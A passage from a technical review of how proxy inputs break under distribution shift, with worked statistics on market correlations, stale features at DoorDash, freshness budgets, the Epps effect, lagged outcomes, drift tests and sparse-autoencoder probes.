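| Size of move, relative to the average | Falls | Rises | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| More than 3 points | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| More than 5 points | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
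| More than 8 points | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| More than 10 points | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

For rises, the correlation declines roughly as a normal distribution predicts. For falls it increases, which the selection effect cannot explain. Longin and Solnik conclude that correlation depends on the direction of the market and not on volatility as such. The gap in correlation between falls and rises was statistically significant for the United States paired with Britain, France and Germany, but not with Japan. The figures for the largest falls are the least certain, because British shares fell by more than 10% in only 19 of the 456 months.

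The pattern also appears within one country. *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, by Ang and Chen, compared groups of US shares with the US market between 1963 and 1998. When both fell, their correlation was about 0.88 on average, while a normal distribution would give about 0.76. When both rose, the correlation did not differ significantly from what a normal distribution would give. The gap in falling markets was larger for small companies and for shares that had recently done badly. It was also significant for oil companies and utilities, which investors traditionally regard as defensive.

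Ang and Chen also measured the slope of each portfolio's return on the market's return, which matters more for a prediction model. For every portfolio they list, the slope was steeper when the market fell than when it rose. In falls, it differed significantly from the value under a normal distribution in all cases but one. Unlike the exchange rates in the 1990s, these shares therefore seem to have had a relation to the market that changed with the market's direction. A model with one fixed slope would underestimate how far they fall with the market.

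The best description they found was a model that switches between two or more regimes, each with its own correlation, though it did not fully reproduce the pattern. They used a simplified example to calculate the cost to an investor who ignores such regimes. If the correlation in falling markets is 0.1 higher than the investor assumes, holding the wrong portfolio is as bad as losing more than 1% of wealth in the high-correlation regime.

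### Organisms under strain

In *Correlations, Risk and Crisis*, Gorban, Smirnova and Tyukina (2009) argue that rising correlation is a general sign of stress. They report that when groups of similar systems, such as patients, trees or companies, face similar strain, correlation and variance typically rise together, even before obvious symptoms of a crisis appear.

*Dynamic and Thermodynamic Models of Adaptation* (Gorban, Tyukina and colleagues, 2021) traces the first evidence to a study of newborn babies in Siberia. Levels of eight types of fat in the babies' blood were more strongly correlated in a city in the Far North than in the temperate zone, although the families had the same ethnic origin. The review also cites exercise tests showing that in healthy people at rest, measurements of the heart and circulation form one correlated group and measurements of breathing another, but under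 heavy exertion the two groups can merge. Inputs that provide separate information about healthy people at rest may therefore be partly redundant in people under strain.

A shared factor would explain much of this. In the example with two measurements, making the factor more variable raised their correlation from 0.2 to 0.5 and the variance of each from 5 to 8. Any strain that affects several measurements, and some individuals more than others, would also raise both. For share prices, higher variance can raise the correlation even if the slopes stay the same, so a rise in both is weak evidence that the links between companies have changed.

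The effect also has exceptions. Gorban and colleagues report that correlations fall again when organisms are close to death, while variance keeps rising, but they call the evidence ambiguous. If they are right, an alarm that monitors only correlations could miss the sickest patients, because healthy organisms have low correlations too. Their theory also predicts the opposite pattern in some cases where harmful factors amplify each other. They say none of the existing explanations is completely satisfactory. The 2009 paper also says there is no proof that its scenario is the only one, so "universal" is too strong a description of the effect.

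### When a hedge fails

A hedge is an investment that people hold because it should gain when another loses. Investors often use US Treasury bonds and the dollar to hedge against a fall in shares. In April 2025, after the United States announced broad new tariffs, US shares, Treasury bonds and the dollar fell together.

Such a reversal can make a portfolio riskier even if neither shares nor bonds become riskier on their own. Suppose an investor puts half of a portfolio in shares and half in bonds, and the returns on each have a variance of 1. If the correlation between them is r, the portfolio's variance is (1 + r)/2. When r changes from −0.5 to 0.5, the variance rises from 0.25 to 0.75.

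Other hedges fail when a correlation weakens. If a bank buys one asset and bets against a similar one, each with a variance of 1, the variance of the combined position is 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the assets. A fall in the correlation from 0.95 to 0.8 therefore quadruples the variance, from 0.1 to 0.4.

JPMorgan suffered a loss of this kind in 2012, known as the London Whale. The bank held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. According to *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress testing* (Packham and Woebbeking, 2019), the bank wanted to reduce its risk in late 2011 without selling at a loss, so it enlarged the portfolio and relied on similar positions to offset each other. It lost $6.2 billion, partly because these positions stopped moving together. The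 portfolio's size relative to the market was a separate risk.

Packham and Woebbeking propose testing a portfolio against correlations that have not occurred yet. In their model, the correlation between two positions depends on how much they differ in features such as maturity and credit quality:

correlation = exp(−(β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …))

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the differences, and each β sets how much a difference reduces the correlation. If two contracts differ only in maturity, by one unit, a β of 0.05 gives a correlation of 0.95 and a β of 0.22 gives 0.80. A bank can raise one β at a time and see how much riskier its portfolio becomes.

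The test showed that the London Whale portfolio was very risky, but Packham and Woebbeking ran it after the loss, when they already knew that correlations had been the weak point. A bank that runs the test in advance has to decide how large a change in β to allow for. It can use past changes as a guide, but the next crisis may bring a larger one.

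## Stale and lagged inputs

A proxy can fail even in ordinary conditions because it reaches the model late. A late value is itself a proxy for the current one, and its accuracy depends on how fast the quantity changes. An adult patient's height from last year is as useful as today's, but a creatinine result from yesterday morning can miss a kidney injury that happened overnight.

### How error grows with age

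Let x_t be an input at step t, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let r be the correlation between one step and the next:

x_t = r·x_{t−1} + noise of variance 1 − r²

Two values k steps apart then have a correlation of r^k. The target is Y_t = x_t + ε_t, where no model can predict ε_t. If a model receives the value from k steps ago and multiplies it by a coefficient b, its MSE is the variance of ε plus an added error of

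1 − 2b·r^k + b²

A model that does not use the input x has an added error of 1, the variance of x. Using a late value is therefore worse than using no input when its coefficient b exceeds 2r^k. The best coefficient is r^k, which gives an added error of 1 − r^(2k).

Suppose each step is a day, the value is five days old and r is 0.9, so r^5 is 0.59. A model trained on current values has learned b = 1, while one trained on values that were also five days old has learned b = 0.59. The table shows the added error of each model before and after x starts to change faster and r falls to 0.5.

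| Model | Added error at r = 0.9 | Added error at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on current values (b = 1) | 0.82 | 1.94 |
| Trained on equally late values (b = 0.59) | 0.65 | 1.31 |
| Refitted for the new pace (b = 0.03) | – | 1.00 |
| No input | 1 | 1 |

Training on equally late data helps only until the pace changes, as it may in a crisis. After that, both models do worse than one that never had the input. Just over half of the increase from 0.65 to 1.31 comes from lost information, which only fresher data can restore. The rest comes from the outdated coefficient.

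Fresher data can also cause errors. If the hospital speeds up its laboratory and the model with b = 0.59 starts receiving current values, it reacts too weakly and has an added error of 0.17, where a refitted model would have none. Luijken and colleagues found the same effect when a proxy became more precise after training.

In this example the late values have the same distribution as the current ones, so a change in delay changes P(Y | X) but not P(X). This is a pure concept shift, and someone who monitors only the inputs would not notice it.

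Values often differ in age. If half of them are current and half are five days old, the best single coefficient is 0.80 and the average added error is 0.37. A model that also receives the age of each value can use a coefficient of 1 for current values and 0.59 for old ones, which lowers the average added error to 0.33. The example also leaves out trends. In it, older readings add nothing once the model has the latest one, but if a patient's creatinine has been rising for days, two old readings predict today's level better than one.

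### Training-serving skew

Training-serving skew is a difference between the input values a model receives in training and those it receives in use. It arises easily because developers usually reconstruct the training inputs later from stored records. For example, a hospital's database may list a blood test under the time a nurse drew the sample. If developers use that time to match tests to patients, the training data will include results that were not yet available at the moment of prediction.

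Careful matching by time prevents this leak, but the developers still have to know how late each value will be. Suppose they assume inputs will be one day old, but in use they are three days old. With r = 0.9, the model learns b = 0.9, and the added error is 0.19 in the developers' test and 0.50 in use. Retraining on three-day-old values lowers the added error in use only to 0.47. Most of the gap between test and use therefore comes from testing on fresher inputs than the model gets in use, and better training data cannot remove that part of the error.

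### The DoorDash case

The food delivery company DoorDash had this problem with a model that ranks restaurant advertisements in its app by how likely a customer is to order. *Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last-mile Delivery Marketplace* (Li, Chu et al., 2025) reports that a new version's AUC was 4.3% lower in the live system than in tests on past data. The new version had many additional inputs, most of which described customers' past behaviour. The engineers had built the training data for these inputs by matching each advertisement view with values from the day before.

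They considered three explanations: the inputs in the live system might differ from those in training, customers might have changed their behaviour, or the software running the model might be faulty. A change in customer behaviour was plausible because the training data were three months old at launch.

To find out, the engineers ran the new model twice on advertisements customers had seen in September. With the inputs the live system had logged, its AUC was 1.80% below the existing model's. With inputs reconstructed from the day before, it was 2.45% above. The model, advertisements and outcomes were the same in both runs, so the 4.25-point difference must have come from the inputs. On June data, the new model with reconstructed inputs scored 2.50% above the existing model, almost the same as in September, so changes in customers' behaviour seem to have contributed little.

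A post on the company's blog, *How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models* (Song, Miao and Kumar, 2024), gives slightly lower figures for the reconstructed inputs (2.05% and about 2.1%), but they support the same conclusion.

One cause was the delay in updating DoorDash's feature store, a database of precomputed inputs that a model can read quickly. Li and colleagues report that new values could take one to two days to reach it. According to Song and colleagues, most values in the logs described what customers had done two to three days earlier, while the training data was built assuming a one-day delay.

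The other cause was expired values that remained in the feature store. The store overwrote old entries when new ones arrived, but did not promptly delete entries that had no replacement. For example, a customer who has not ordered for a month should have no entry for orders in the past week. The training data would record a missing value, which DoorDash replaced with zero, but the live system could still supply a count from weeks ago. In the lag formula, if b = 1, a value so old that r^k is almost zero adds an error of nearly 2, whereas replacing it with the average would add only 1.

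Song and colleagues estimated how common such leftovers were by counting every value older than four days as a leftover. Among the ten most important new inputs, the share ranged from about 1% to 46%. Inputs were most vulnerable if they covered short periods or changed a lot from day to day.

For nine of these ten inputs, only about 4% to 11% of the values across everyone in the database changed from one day to the next. But the changes were probably mostly among active customers, who also see the most advertisements, which may explain why a few days' delay mattered so much.

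To test the effect of age directly, the engineers trained four models, each on inputs of a different age, from one day to four. Accuracy on past data fell as the inputs got older, and it fell most between one day and two. The lag formula is similar in that each further day adds less error than the one before.

DoorDash used two remedies. The quick one was to build the training data with the delay that best matched the live system, but this doesn't reproduce leftover values. The slower one was to log the inputs at the moment of each prediction and train on the logs. The training data then contains exactly the same delays and leftover values as the live inputs, but engineers have to wait for enough data whenever they add an input, and the logging puts more load on the system.

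The gap between tests and live use shrank from 4.3% to 0.76%. Song and colleagues credit the quick remedy, while Li and colleagues describe a combination of both remedies. Neither account shows how much of the change came from higher accuracy in the live system and how much from a more realistic test. The final version raised the share of customers who ordered by 1.6%, but it also had new inputs, so the remedies alone may have raised it by less.

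The blog also suggests that DoorDash's earlier tree-based models were less affected because a small difference in an input often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged. It gives no measurements to support this.

An input can also be current while what the model has learned about it is out of date. Systems that predict clicks often represent each category, such as a type of product, by a list of learned numbers, and retrain on new data at regular intervals. If a category is absent from the new data, its numbers stay the same while the rest of the network changes. *Feature Staleness Aware Incremental Learning for CTR Prediction* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found lower AUC on examples whose categories had been absent for longer. Rare categories are harder to learn anyway, which could explain part of this. But mixing old examples of the absent categories back into training improved accuracy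 on them, so the missed updates seem to have mattered too.

### Freshness budgets

Before a system goes live, engineers can calculate how old its inputs may become. Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, does this for inputs that count recent events, such as card payments in the last minute. The age of a value has an upper limit:

age ≤ L + W + d

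L is the time an event takes to enter the system, W is the time between updates, and d is the delay when the model reads the value. In Rajula's system, W is also the length of the window over which the pipeline aggregates events.

The freshness budget is the greatest age that a decision can tolerate, D, minus the actual age. Even immediately after an update, a value is already L + d old. If D is less than that, the value is always too old, however often the model reads it. Rajula expresses D as a multiple m of the upper limit, so the threshold is

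m* = (L + d) / (L + W + d)

One of the inputs has L = 15 seconds and W = 10 seconds. If d is negligible, its age varies between 15 and 25 seconds and m* is 0.6. This input is never recent enough for a decision with a 12-second limit on data age, but it is recent enough about half the time if the limit is 20 seconds.

Rajula tested the threshold with five inputs and a rule that replaced any value over budget with the last value within budget. In a simulation, 92% of decisions were wrong up to m = 0.50, 10% at 0.51 and 0.4% from 0.52 upward. The lowest threshold among the five inputs was 0.5012. Waiting for fresh values instead never produced more than 2.4% wrong decisions, but it delayed decisions by up to several seconds.

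The second test used real software, with Apache Kafka to transmit the events, Redis to store the values for the model and PostgreSQL to keep a complete record for comparison. The error rate was 35% at m = 0.45, 1.5% at 0.50 and zero at 0.55 and 0.70. Four settings are too few to confirm Rajula's claim that the change came exactly where the formula predicted, and errors had almost disappeared at 0.50, slightly below the threshold. Between 4% and 6% of the values were older than the upper limit, usually by a fraction of a second, all after the computer had briefly stalled.

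A test can miss stale inputs because of when the model reads them. At m = 0.70, an input with L and W of one second each is too old after 1.4 seconds. Its age varies evenly between 1 and 2 seconds, so about 60% of the values should be too old. With the real software, 59.8% were too old, but none were in the simulation, because the simulated model always read the value just after an update. Once Rajula randomised the timing, the simulation gave 59.9%.

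The evidence comes from a single independent researcher, who used artificial events from one source and a fixed decision rule instead of a trained model. The error rates therefore do not show how much stale inputs would degrade performance in a real application. The age limit depends less on these choices because it follows from adding up the delays.

The formulas also don't determine how to choose D. In the lag example, an input with coefficient b helps as long as r^k exceeds b/2. With b = 0.59, that allows values up to 11 days old at r = 0.9 but only one day old at r = 0.5. A budget set in a quiet period can therefore be far too generous if r later falls.

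### Which inputs to refresh first

When a system cannot keep every value current, updating the oldest one first can waste updates. Suppose a model uses two inputs, each with a coefficient of 1. One is 20 days old and changes slowly, with r = 0.99, and the other is five days old, with r = 0.9. Refreshing the older input would remove 0.36 of added error, while refreshing the newer one would remove 0.82.

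*RALF* (Wooders, Mo and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature store that uses the model's prediction errors to choose which entries to update. For each entry, such as a customer or a machine, it estimates how much error out-of-date values have caused in total, by comparing errors since the last update with those just after that update. It then updates the entry with the largest total. Entries that the model rarely reads accumulate little error and can wait.

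In the main experiment, the method predicted the processor use of 275,077 virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It lowered the error by 13% on average compared with updating the machines in turn, and by 2% to 32.7% at different times. In a smaller simulation with 68 time series, it predicted more accurately than updating in turn, even though its values were older on average.

Wooders and colleagues also report that the method came within 1% of the error with unlimited updates while making "61% fewer" of them, which they equate with 1.6 times less. These figures do not match. A 61% reduction would be about 2.6 times less, and 1.6 times less would be a reduction of about 38%, so the saving in computation is less certain than the gain in accuracy.

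The method depends on learning the true outcomes soon after the predictions. That is realistic for processor use, which the system measures every few minutes, but not for predicting whether a patient will survive the year. The method could also waste updates on a proxy that no longer tracks the outcome, because a new reading does not restore the correlation. Subtracting the error that remains just after an update guards against this, but Wooders and colleagues left that step out in practice because these errors were small in their data.

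### Prices recorded at different times

Delay also distorts measured correlations. The price of a share in a database is usually that of its last trade, which may have been minutes earlier. If two shares last traded at different times, their recorded price changes cover different periods, and news that moved both shares may appear in only one of the recorded changes.

Suppose the price changes of two shares have a correlation of 0.8, and the database records the second share s minutes late. Over an interval of T minutes, the recorded changes overlap for only T − s minutes, so for T > s the measured correlation is

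0.8 × (1 − s/T)

With a one-minute delay, the correlation between the two shares' changes is 0 for one-minute changes, 0.64 for five-minute changes and 0.79 for hourly changes. The missing correlation appears between the first share's previous change and the second share's current one. For five-minute changes, this lagged correlation is 0.16, and 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

Measured correlations fall at short intervals, often by a large amount. This is called the Epps effect, after the economist who reported it for shares in 1979. *Anomaly detection in European cryptocurrency exchange-traded products* (2026) compares four investment products that track cryptocurrencies. Their correlations with each other range from 0.17 to 0.44 for one-minute changes and from 0.75 to 0.98 for daily changes.

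Differences in trading times explain part of the Epps effect. Tóth and Kertész, in *On the origin of the Epps effect*, note that measured correlations rise when researchers use only simultaneous trades. *Financial correlations at ultra-high frequency* (2010) shows mathematically that recording prices at different times can make the effect appear in price series that do not otherwise have it.

If that were the whole explanation, more frequent trading should weaken the effect. In the formula, shares that trade ten times as often have a tenth of the delay, so the correlation should reach its full value over intervals a tenth as long. *The Epps effect revisited* (2007) tested this with US shares between 1993 and 2003. Trading became about five to ten times more frequent, but the correlation did not recover over measurably shorter intervals. Some of the effect may therefore be real, for example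 because traders take time to respond to news, however often a share trades. *Correlation emergence in two coupled simulated limit order books* (2024) lists two further causes: one share may regularly follow another, and exchanges let prices move only in fixed steps.

The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Hayashi and Yoshida's 2005 estimator corrects for different trading times by multiplying each pair of price changes whose periods overlap and adding up the products. In simulations for *Revisiting the Epps effect using volume time averaging* (2019), it generally gave the same correlation whether or not the prices were recorded at the same times, except for a process that keeps returning to its average, as x does in the lag example. If one price really responds later than another, there is no recording error to correct, and the right correlation depends on how long the investor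 plans to hold the shares.

An investor who ignores the problem will underestimate risk. In the earlier example of a portfolio split equally between two assets, a correlation of 0.3 in one-minute data would suggest a variance of 0.65, but if the daily correlation is 0.85, the variance is 0.93. Similarly, if a prediction model learns from misaligned data how one share follows another, its slope will be too flat once someone aligns the data.

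### Old outcomes or new proxies

Outcomes can lag as well as inputs. A model that predicts what will happen to people over two years can learn only from people who arrived at least two years ago. Its developers could instead train it on more recent arrivals to predict a short-term outcome as a proxy for the long-term one.

Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts*, compare these options with a hybrid. Let Y be the two-year outcome, S the one-year outcome and X a person's characteristics. The older group has data on both outcomes, and the newer group has data only on S. The hybrid works in two steps:

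1. In the older group, learn to predict Y from S and X.
2. Use that model to fill in the missing Y for the newer group, then learn to predict the filled-in values from X alone.

The second step is necessary because the prediction is meant for people who have just arrived, and they do not yet have a one-year outcome either.

Bansak and colleagues prove a theorem about the error of each option when the world changes through many small random shocks. They assume that the shocks average zero, that one period's shock does not help to predict the next, that rare events change less than common ones, and that data are unlimited. Let κ measure how much the world changed between the older group and the newer one. Let v(Y | X) be the variance of Y that X leaves unexplained, and so on for other variables. Apart from small terms, the errors are

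old data on Y: κ·v(Y | X) + K

new data on S: B + κ·v(Y − S | X) + K

hybrid: κ·v(Y | S, X) + K

K is the error from changes since the newer group arrived, which is unavoidable under every option. B is the average squared difference between the predictions of Y and S from X, after putting both on the same scale. These errors measure the distance from the best possible prediction, so they exclude the unpredictable part of each person's outcome.

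For example, suppose v(Y | X) is 1 and S explains 60% of it, so that v(Y | S, X) is 0.4. Suppose also that v(Y − S | X) is 0.4, B is 0.05, and κ and K are both 0.1. The error is then 0.20 with old data, 0.19 with the short-term outcome and 0.14 with the hybrid. Under these assumptions, the hybrid never does worse than the others, because knowing S cannot increase the unexplained variance of Y. If S is useless, the hybrid gives the same result as the old data.

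A second theorem drops the assumption about rare and common events but requires the relation of Y to S and X to stay constant. The hybrid is again at least as good as either alternative. Bansak and colleagues give the example of an economic disruption that makes jobs hard to find but lets most people keep the ones they have. First-year employment changes a lot, while its relation to second-year employment changes much less.

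They applied the method to asylum seekers in the Netherlands, where a model could suggest which of 35 regions offers each family the best chance of work. Y was the share of the first two years that a person spent working, and S was the share of the first year. To make predictions for people who arrived in summer 2018, the models could use two-year outcomes only for arrivals before June 2016 and one-year outcomes for arrivals before June 2017.

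The table shows the MSE of the three options, multiplied by 1,000. For the other rows, the researchers shuffled part of the data to weaken the link between the two outcomes, make the older data less relevant, or both.

| Data | Old data on Y | New data on S | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 10.1 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| Weaker link between S and Y | 10.1 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Older data less relevant | 12.6 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
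| Both changes | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.2 |

On the actual data, the hybrid's error was 25% lower than with old data and 20% lower than with the short-term outcome. The researchers measured these errors against the predictions of another model, trained on all the data including the 2018 arrivals, so any faults in that model affect the comparison. The practical benefit was also smaller than the reduction in error might imply. When an algorithm used the predictions to assign families to regions, the hybrid gave the largest estimated gain in employment, but the short-term outcome came close. Assignments depend only on which regions suit which families best, and a more accurate forecast often doesn't change that.

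The one-year outcome was an unusually convenient proxy here because the first year is half of the two-year period. It accounted for 62.5% of the variation in Y, and it would still have accounted for 50% if employment in the two years had been equally variable but unrelated. Many short-term outcomes, such as a blood test after a month in a trial that measures survival, are not part of the long-term outcome.

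The shuffled data are also a better test of a weak proxy than of a broken one. The researchers weakened the link between S and Y in the whole dataset, so the hybrid could learn from the older group that S was less informative. If the link changed only in the newer group, the first step would learn a relation that no longer held. For example, a new subsidy might pay employers to hire refugees for only one year. First-year employment would rise, and the hybrid would overestimate employment in the second year.

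Bansak and colleagues point out another exception. The older data may be the better guide if the newer group arrived in an unusual year, such as during a pandemic, and conditions have since returned to normal. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that one change does not tend to reverse the last.

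## Detecting a broken proxy

Evidence that a proxy has broken becomes available in stages. A hospital, for example, has a patient's blood tests first, then the model's prediction, and learns the outcome days or months later. Methods that need only the inputs therefore give the earliest warning, but they miss breaks that don't change the distribution of the inputs.

### Tests on single inputs

The simplest monitoring compares each input's recent values with its values in training. For a numerical input, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of training observations at or below each value with the share of new observations and takes the largest gap. If nothing has changed and the training set is very large, the gap exceeds 1.36/√n in only 5% of samples of n new observations, which gives a threshold of 0.136 for 100 patients. A drug that raised every creatinine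 reading by one standard deviation would produce a gap of about 0.38, so 100 patients would be more than enough to detect it.

With large samples, the test also flags harmless changes. For 10,000 patients, a rise of one twentieth of a standard deviation produces a gap of 0.02, which exceeds the threshold of 0.0136. In the linear example with a hidden cause, a rise of that size in X adds only about 0.002 to an MSE of 1.5. False alarms accumulate across inputs. A hospital that tests 100 unchanged inputs at the 5% level gets five false alarms on average each time.

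*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) combines such tests into one drift score. The score uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for numerical inputs and, for categorical inputs, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each category occurs. According to the paper, the score misses some kinds of shift, including changes in how inputs interact.

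The correlation between two variables can change even when the distribution of each stays the same. Suppose a model uses creatinine and urea, two waste products that the kidneys remove. The hospital standardises both to mean 0 and variance 1, both are normally distributed, and their correlation is 0.8. A software update then flips the sign of every urea value. Urea's distribution is symmetric about 0, so it doesn't change, and the update doesn't affect creatinine. Tests that check each variable separately therefore can't detect that the correlation is now −0.8.

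Monitoring the model's predictions would help in this case. If the model averages the two inputs, the variance of that average falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

### Tests on several inputs together

A test on the joint distribution can detect the flipped sign without knowing which combination of inputs the model uses. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this by comparing how similar observations are within and between two samples. The similarity of two patients a and b, each described by a list of input values, is often

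k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|² / 2w²)

Here |a − b| is the distance between the patients and w sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical patients have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. The test has four steps:

1. Average the similarity over pairs of training patients.
2. Average it over pairs of new patients.
3. Average it over pairs with one patient from each group.
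4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.

The result is the squared MMD. It is zero on average if both groups come from the same distribution, because pairs between groups are then as similar as pairs within them. In the example with the flipped sign and w = 1, the average similarity is 0.394 within each group and 0.333 between them, so the squared MMD is 2 × 0.394 − 2 × 0.333 = 0.12.

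To check whether a result is larger than chance would produce, the hospital can pool the patients, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculate the value, repeating the whole process, say, 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a value at least as large as the real one, the result counts as a shift.

With this similarity measure, MMD can detect any difference between two distributions if the samples are large enough. In practice, unchanged inputs can hide a change in the others. Adding ten independent, unchanged inputs to the example would divide the squared MMD by 243 at the same w, while the random variation would shrink much less. A larger w reduces this problem but makes the test less sensitive to fine differences. A positive result also doesn't identify which input changed or whether the change affects the model's accuracy.

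### Monitoring correlations

Tracking the correlation between two inputs is more specific. The sampling error of a correlation r depends on r itself, so statisticians first apply Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For normally distributed variables, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) whatever the correlation. Suppose the hospital knows the usual correlation from a long record. To detect a change from z₀ to z₁ with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, it needs about

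n = 3 + (2.80 / (z₀ − z₁))²

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% probability. A fall in correlation from 0.8 to 0.5 changes z by 0.549, so about 29 patients are enough to detect it. A fall from 0.3 to 0.2 changes z by only 0.107, so detecting it takes about 690 patients. A weak proxy can therefore lose a third of its correlation long before there is enough data to detect the loss reliably.

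The number of patients needed grows with the number of correlations tested. A hundred inputs form 4,950 pairs. If the hospital wants a 5% chance of any false alarm across all of them, it needs about 95 patients to detect the fall from 0.8 to 0.5 and about 2,400 to detect the fall from 0.3 to 0.2.

A correlation can also change because an input varies more or less than before, even if the slope stays the same, so an alarm is a reason to check the slope as well. Monitoring the inputs can only show changes in the correlations among them, but measuring the correlation between a proxy and the target requires observed outcomes.

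### Breaks that leave the inputs unchanged

Some broken proxies are undetectable from the inputs, however many patients the hospital has. In the linear example, the model observes C2 (muscle wasting) and X (creatinine) but not C1 (loss of kidney function), and its prediction is 1.5 C2 + 0.5 X. Suppose a software fault now files each creatinine result under another patient with the same degree of muscle wasting. The reading then reflects the other patient's kidneys:

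X = C1′ − C2 + ε_X

C1′ is an independent copy of C1. It has the same distribution and is also independent of C2 and ε_X, so the joint distribution of C2 and X is exactly as before. The prediction error, however, becomes

Y − Ŷ = C1 − ½C1′ − ½ε_X + ε_Y

The mean squared error (MSE) is now 1 + ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 2.5, up from 1.5 before the fault. A model without creatinine would have an MSE of 2, so the proxy has become harmful. Any test on C2 and X would still give the same results as if the fault had not occurred. With outcome data, about 60 patients would be enough to detect the rise in error at the same test level and power as above.

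Cruder faults are easier to detect. If the software mixed up results among all patients, the MSE would rise to 3, but the correlation between C2 and X would also go from −0.58 to 0, and data from only about 21 patients would be enough to detect that change. In the earlier example where X stopped depending on C1, the variance of X fell from 3 to 2. A second proxy for kidney function would expose even the hidden fault, because the two proxies would no longer agree unless both had broken in the same way.

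Even a visible change in the inputs can have more than one possible cause. Zuo and Wang compare noise added to the hidden cause with noise added to the proxy. Both raise the variance of X by the same amount and leave everything else about the inputs unchanged. Shifting the mean of C1 has the same effect on the inputs as adding a constant to X. The table shows these changes for the model with weights of 1.5 and 0.5.

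| Change after training | Effect on the inputs | MSE with C2 alone | MSE with C2 and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | 1.5 |
| C1 in X replaced by an independent copy | None | 2 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 16 in C1 | Variance of X rises from 3 to 19 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Noise of variance 16 in X | Variance of X rises from 3 to 19 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Mean of C1 rises by 4 | Mean of X rises by 4 | 18 | 5.5 |
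| Constant of 4 added to X | Mean of X rises by 4 | 2 | 5.5 |

Dropping creatinine from the model would cut the mean squared error from 5.5 to 2 if the test had become noisy, but raise it to 18 if patients' kidney function had become more varied. The current model's error is 5.5 in both cases, so the hospital could not use that figure alone to decide whether to drop creatinine. It would have to compare the models with and without creatinine on actual outcomes, or learn from another source, such as the laboratory, what had changed.

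### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A classifier usually gives a probability with each prediction, and some methods use these probabilities to estimate its accuracy on new data. The simplest uses the average confidence as the estimate, so a model that is 80% confident on average should be right 80% of the time. This assumes that the probabilities equal P(Y | X), so the estimate stays correct under covariate shift but can be wrong under concept shift.

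Another version uses a threshold, which helps if a model is generally too confident. Suppose the model is right in 90% of familiar cases, and its confidence exceeds 0.7 in the same percentage of those cases. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 in only 80% of new cases, the estimated accuracy is 80%. The method doesn't need accurate probabilities, but it assumes that confidence above the threshold remains as good a sign of accuracy as it was in training.

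A reversed proxy violates both assumptions. In the earlier classifier with two independent clues, the proxy was right 86% of the time and the true feature 85%, so the model followed the proxy. After the proxy reverses, the clues disagree in 75% of cases instead of 25%. The model's average confidence drops from 86% to 63%, while its accuracy drops to 14%. The fall in confidence is a useful warning, but 63% is still far too high as an estimate of accuracy. If the model had only the proxy, its average confidence would stay at 86%.

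Agreement between models is an alternative signal. On a yes-or-no question, if two models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If each has an error rate of e and their errors are independent, they disagree in a share 2e(1 − e) of cases, so a disagreement rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%. But if both models follow the same proxy, they make the same mistakes, like the ten proxies with a shared error, and they can still agree on every case when their accuracy falls sharply.

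Researchers can relax the assumption of independence by using many models. They plot how often pairs of models agree on new data against how often they agree on familiar data, and assume that accuracy follows the same line. This works only if accuracy on the two kinds of data follows a line, which it did not for the good models on the Camelyon17 tissue slides. Even where the line holds overall, the estimate can be wrong for parts of the data, such as the large subset of chest X-rays on which better models did worse.

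A third approach learns from examples of shifts. As Zuo and Wang describe it, a 2024 method by Deng and Zheng creates many artificially shifted datasets, measures a classifier's accuracy on each, and learns to predict accuracy from each dataset's statistics. The method depends on the real shift resembling the artificial ones.

All these estimates are calculated from the inputs, so none of their variants for numerical targets could detect the misfiled creatinine results. The estimates can predict how a model should perform if certain relations still hold, but they can't test whether those relations hold.

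### Sparse autoencoders on shifted data

In language models, researchers can also look for a shift in the activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Activations can change in ways that aren't obvious from the text itself. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that converts each list into a longer one in which only a few numbers are nonzero. Each entry in the longer list is called a feature or latent, and ideally corresponds to one concept, such as a language or a topic.

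Researchers have tried using these features to flag unfamiliar inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that SAEs can detect minor shifts in prompts that lower a language model's scores on standard benchmarks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) aims to detect changes in both P(X) and P(Y | X). But its detector receives only the input, so it can detect a change in P(Y | X) only if the inputs change too.

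A harder test is whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features still represent the same concepts on shifted data. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. Like any classifier, a probe can learn a proxy for the concept. If SAE features match real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should be less likely to learn a proxy.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with eight datasets in which the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language. Probes on SAE features often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. One task was to recognise whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A single feature that served as a proxy for this concept had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on French translations,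 because it did not respond to the French phrase.

The researchers also asked a language model to rank features by relevance and removed the least relevant ones. On two of the three tasks they tried, this raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the probes had lost. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from features that fail to generalise, not from irrelevant features included by chance.

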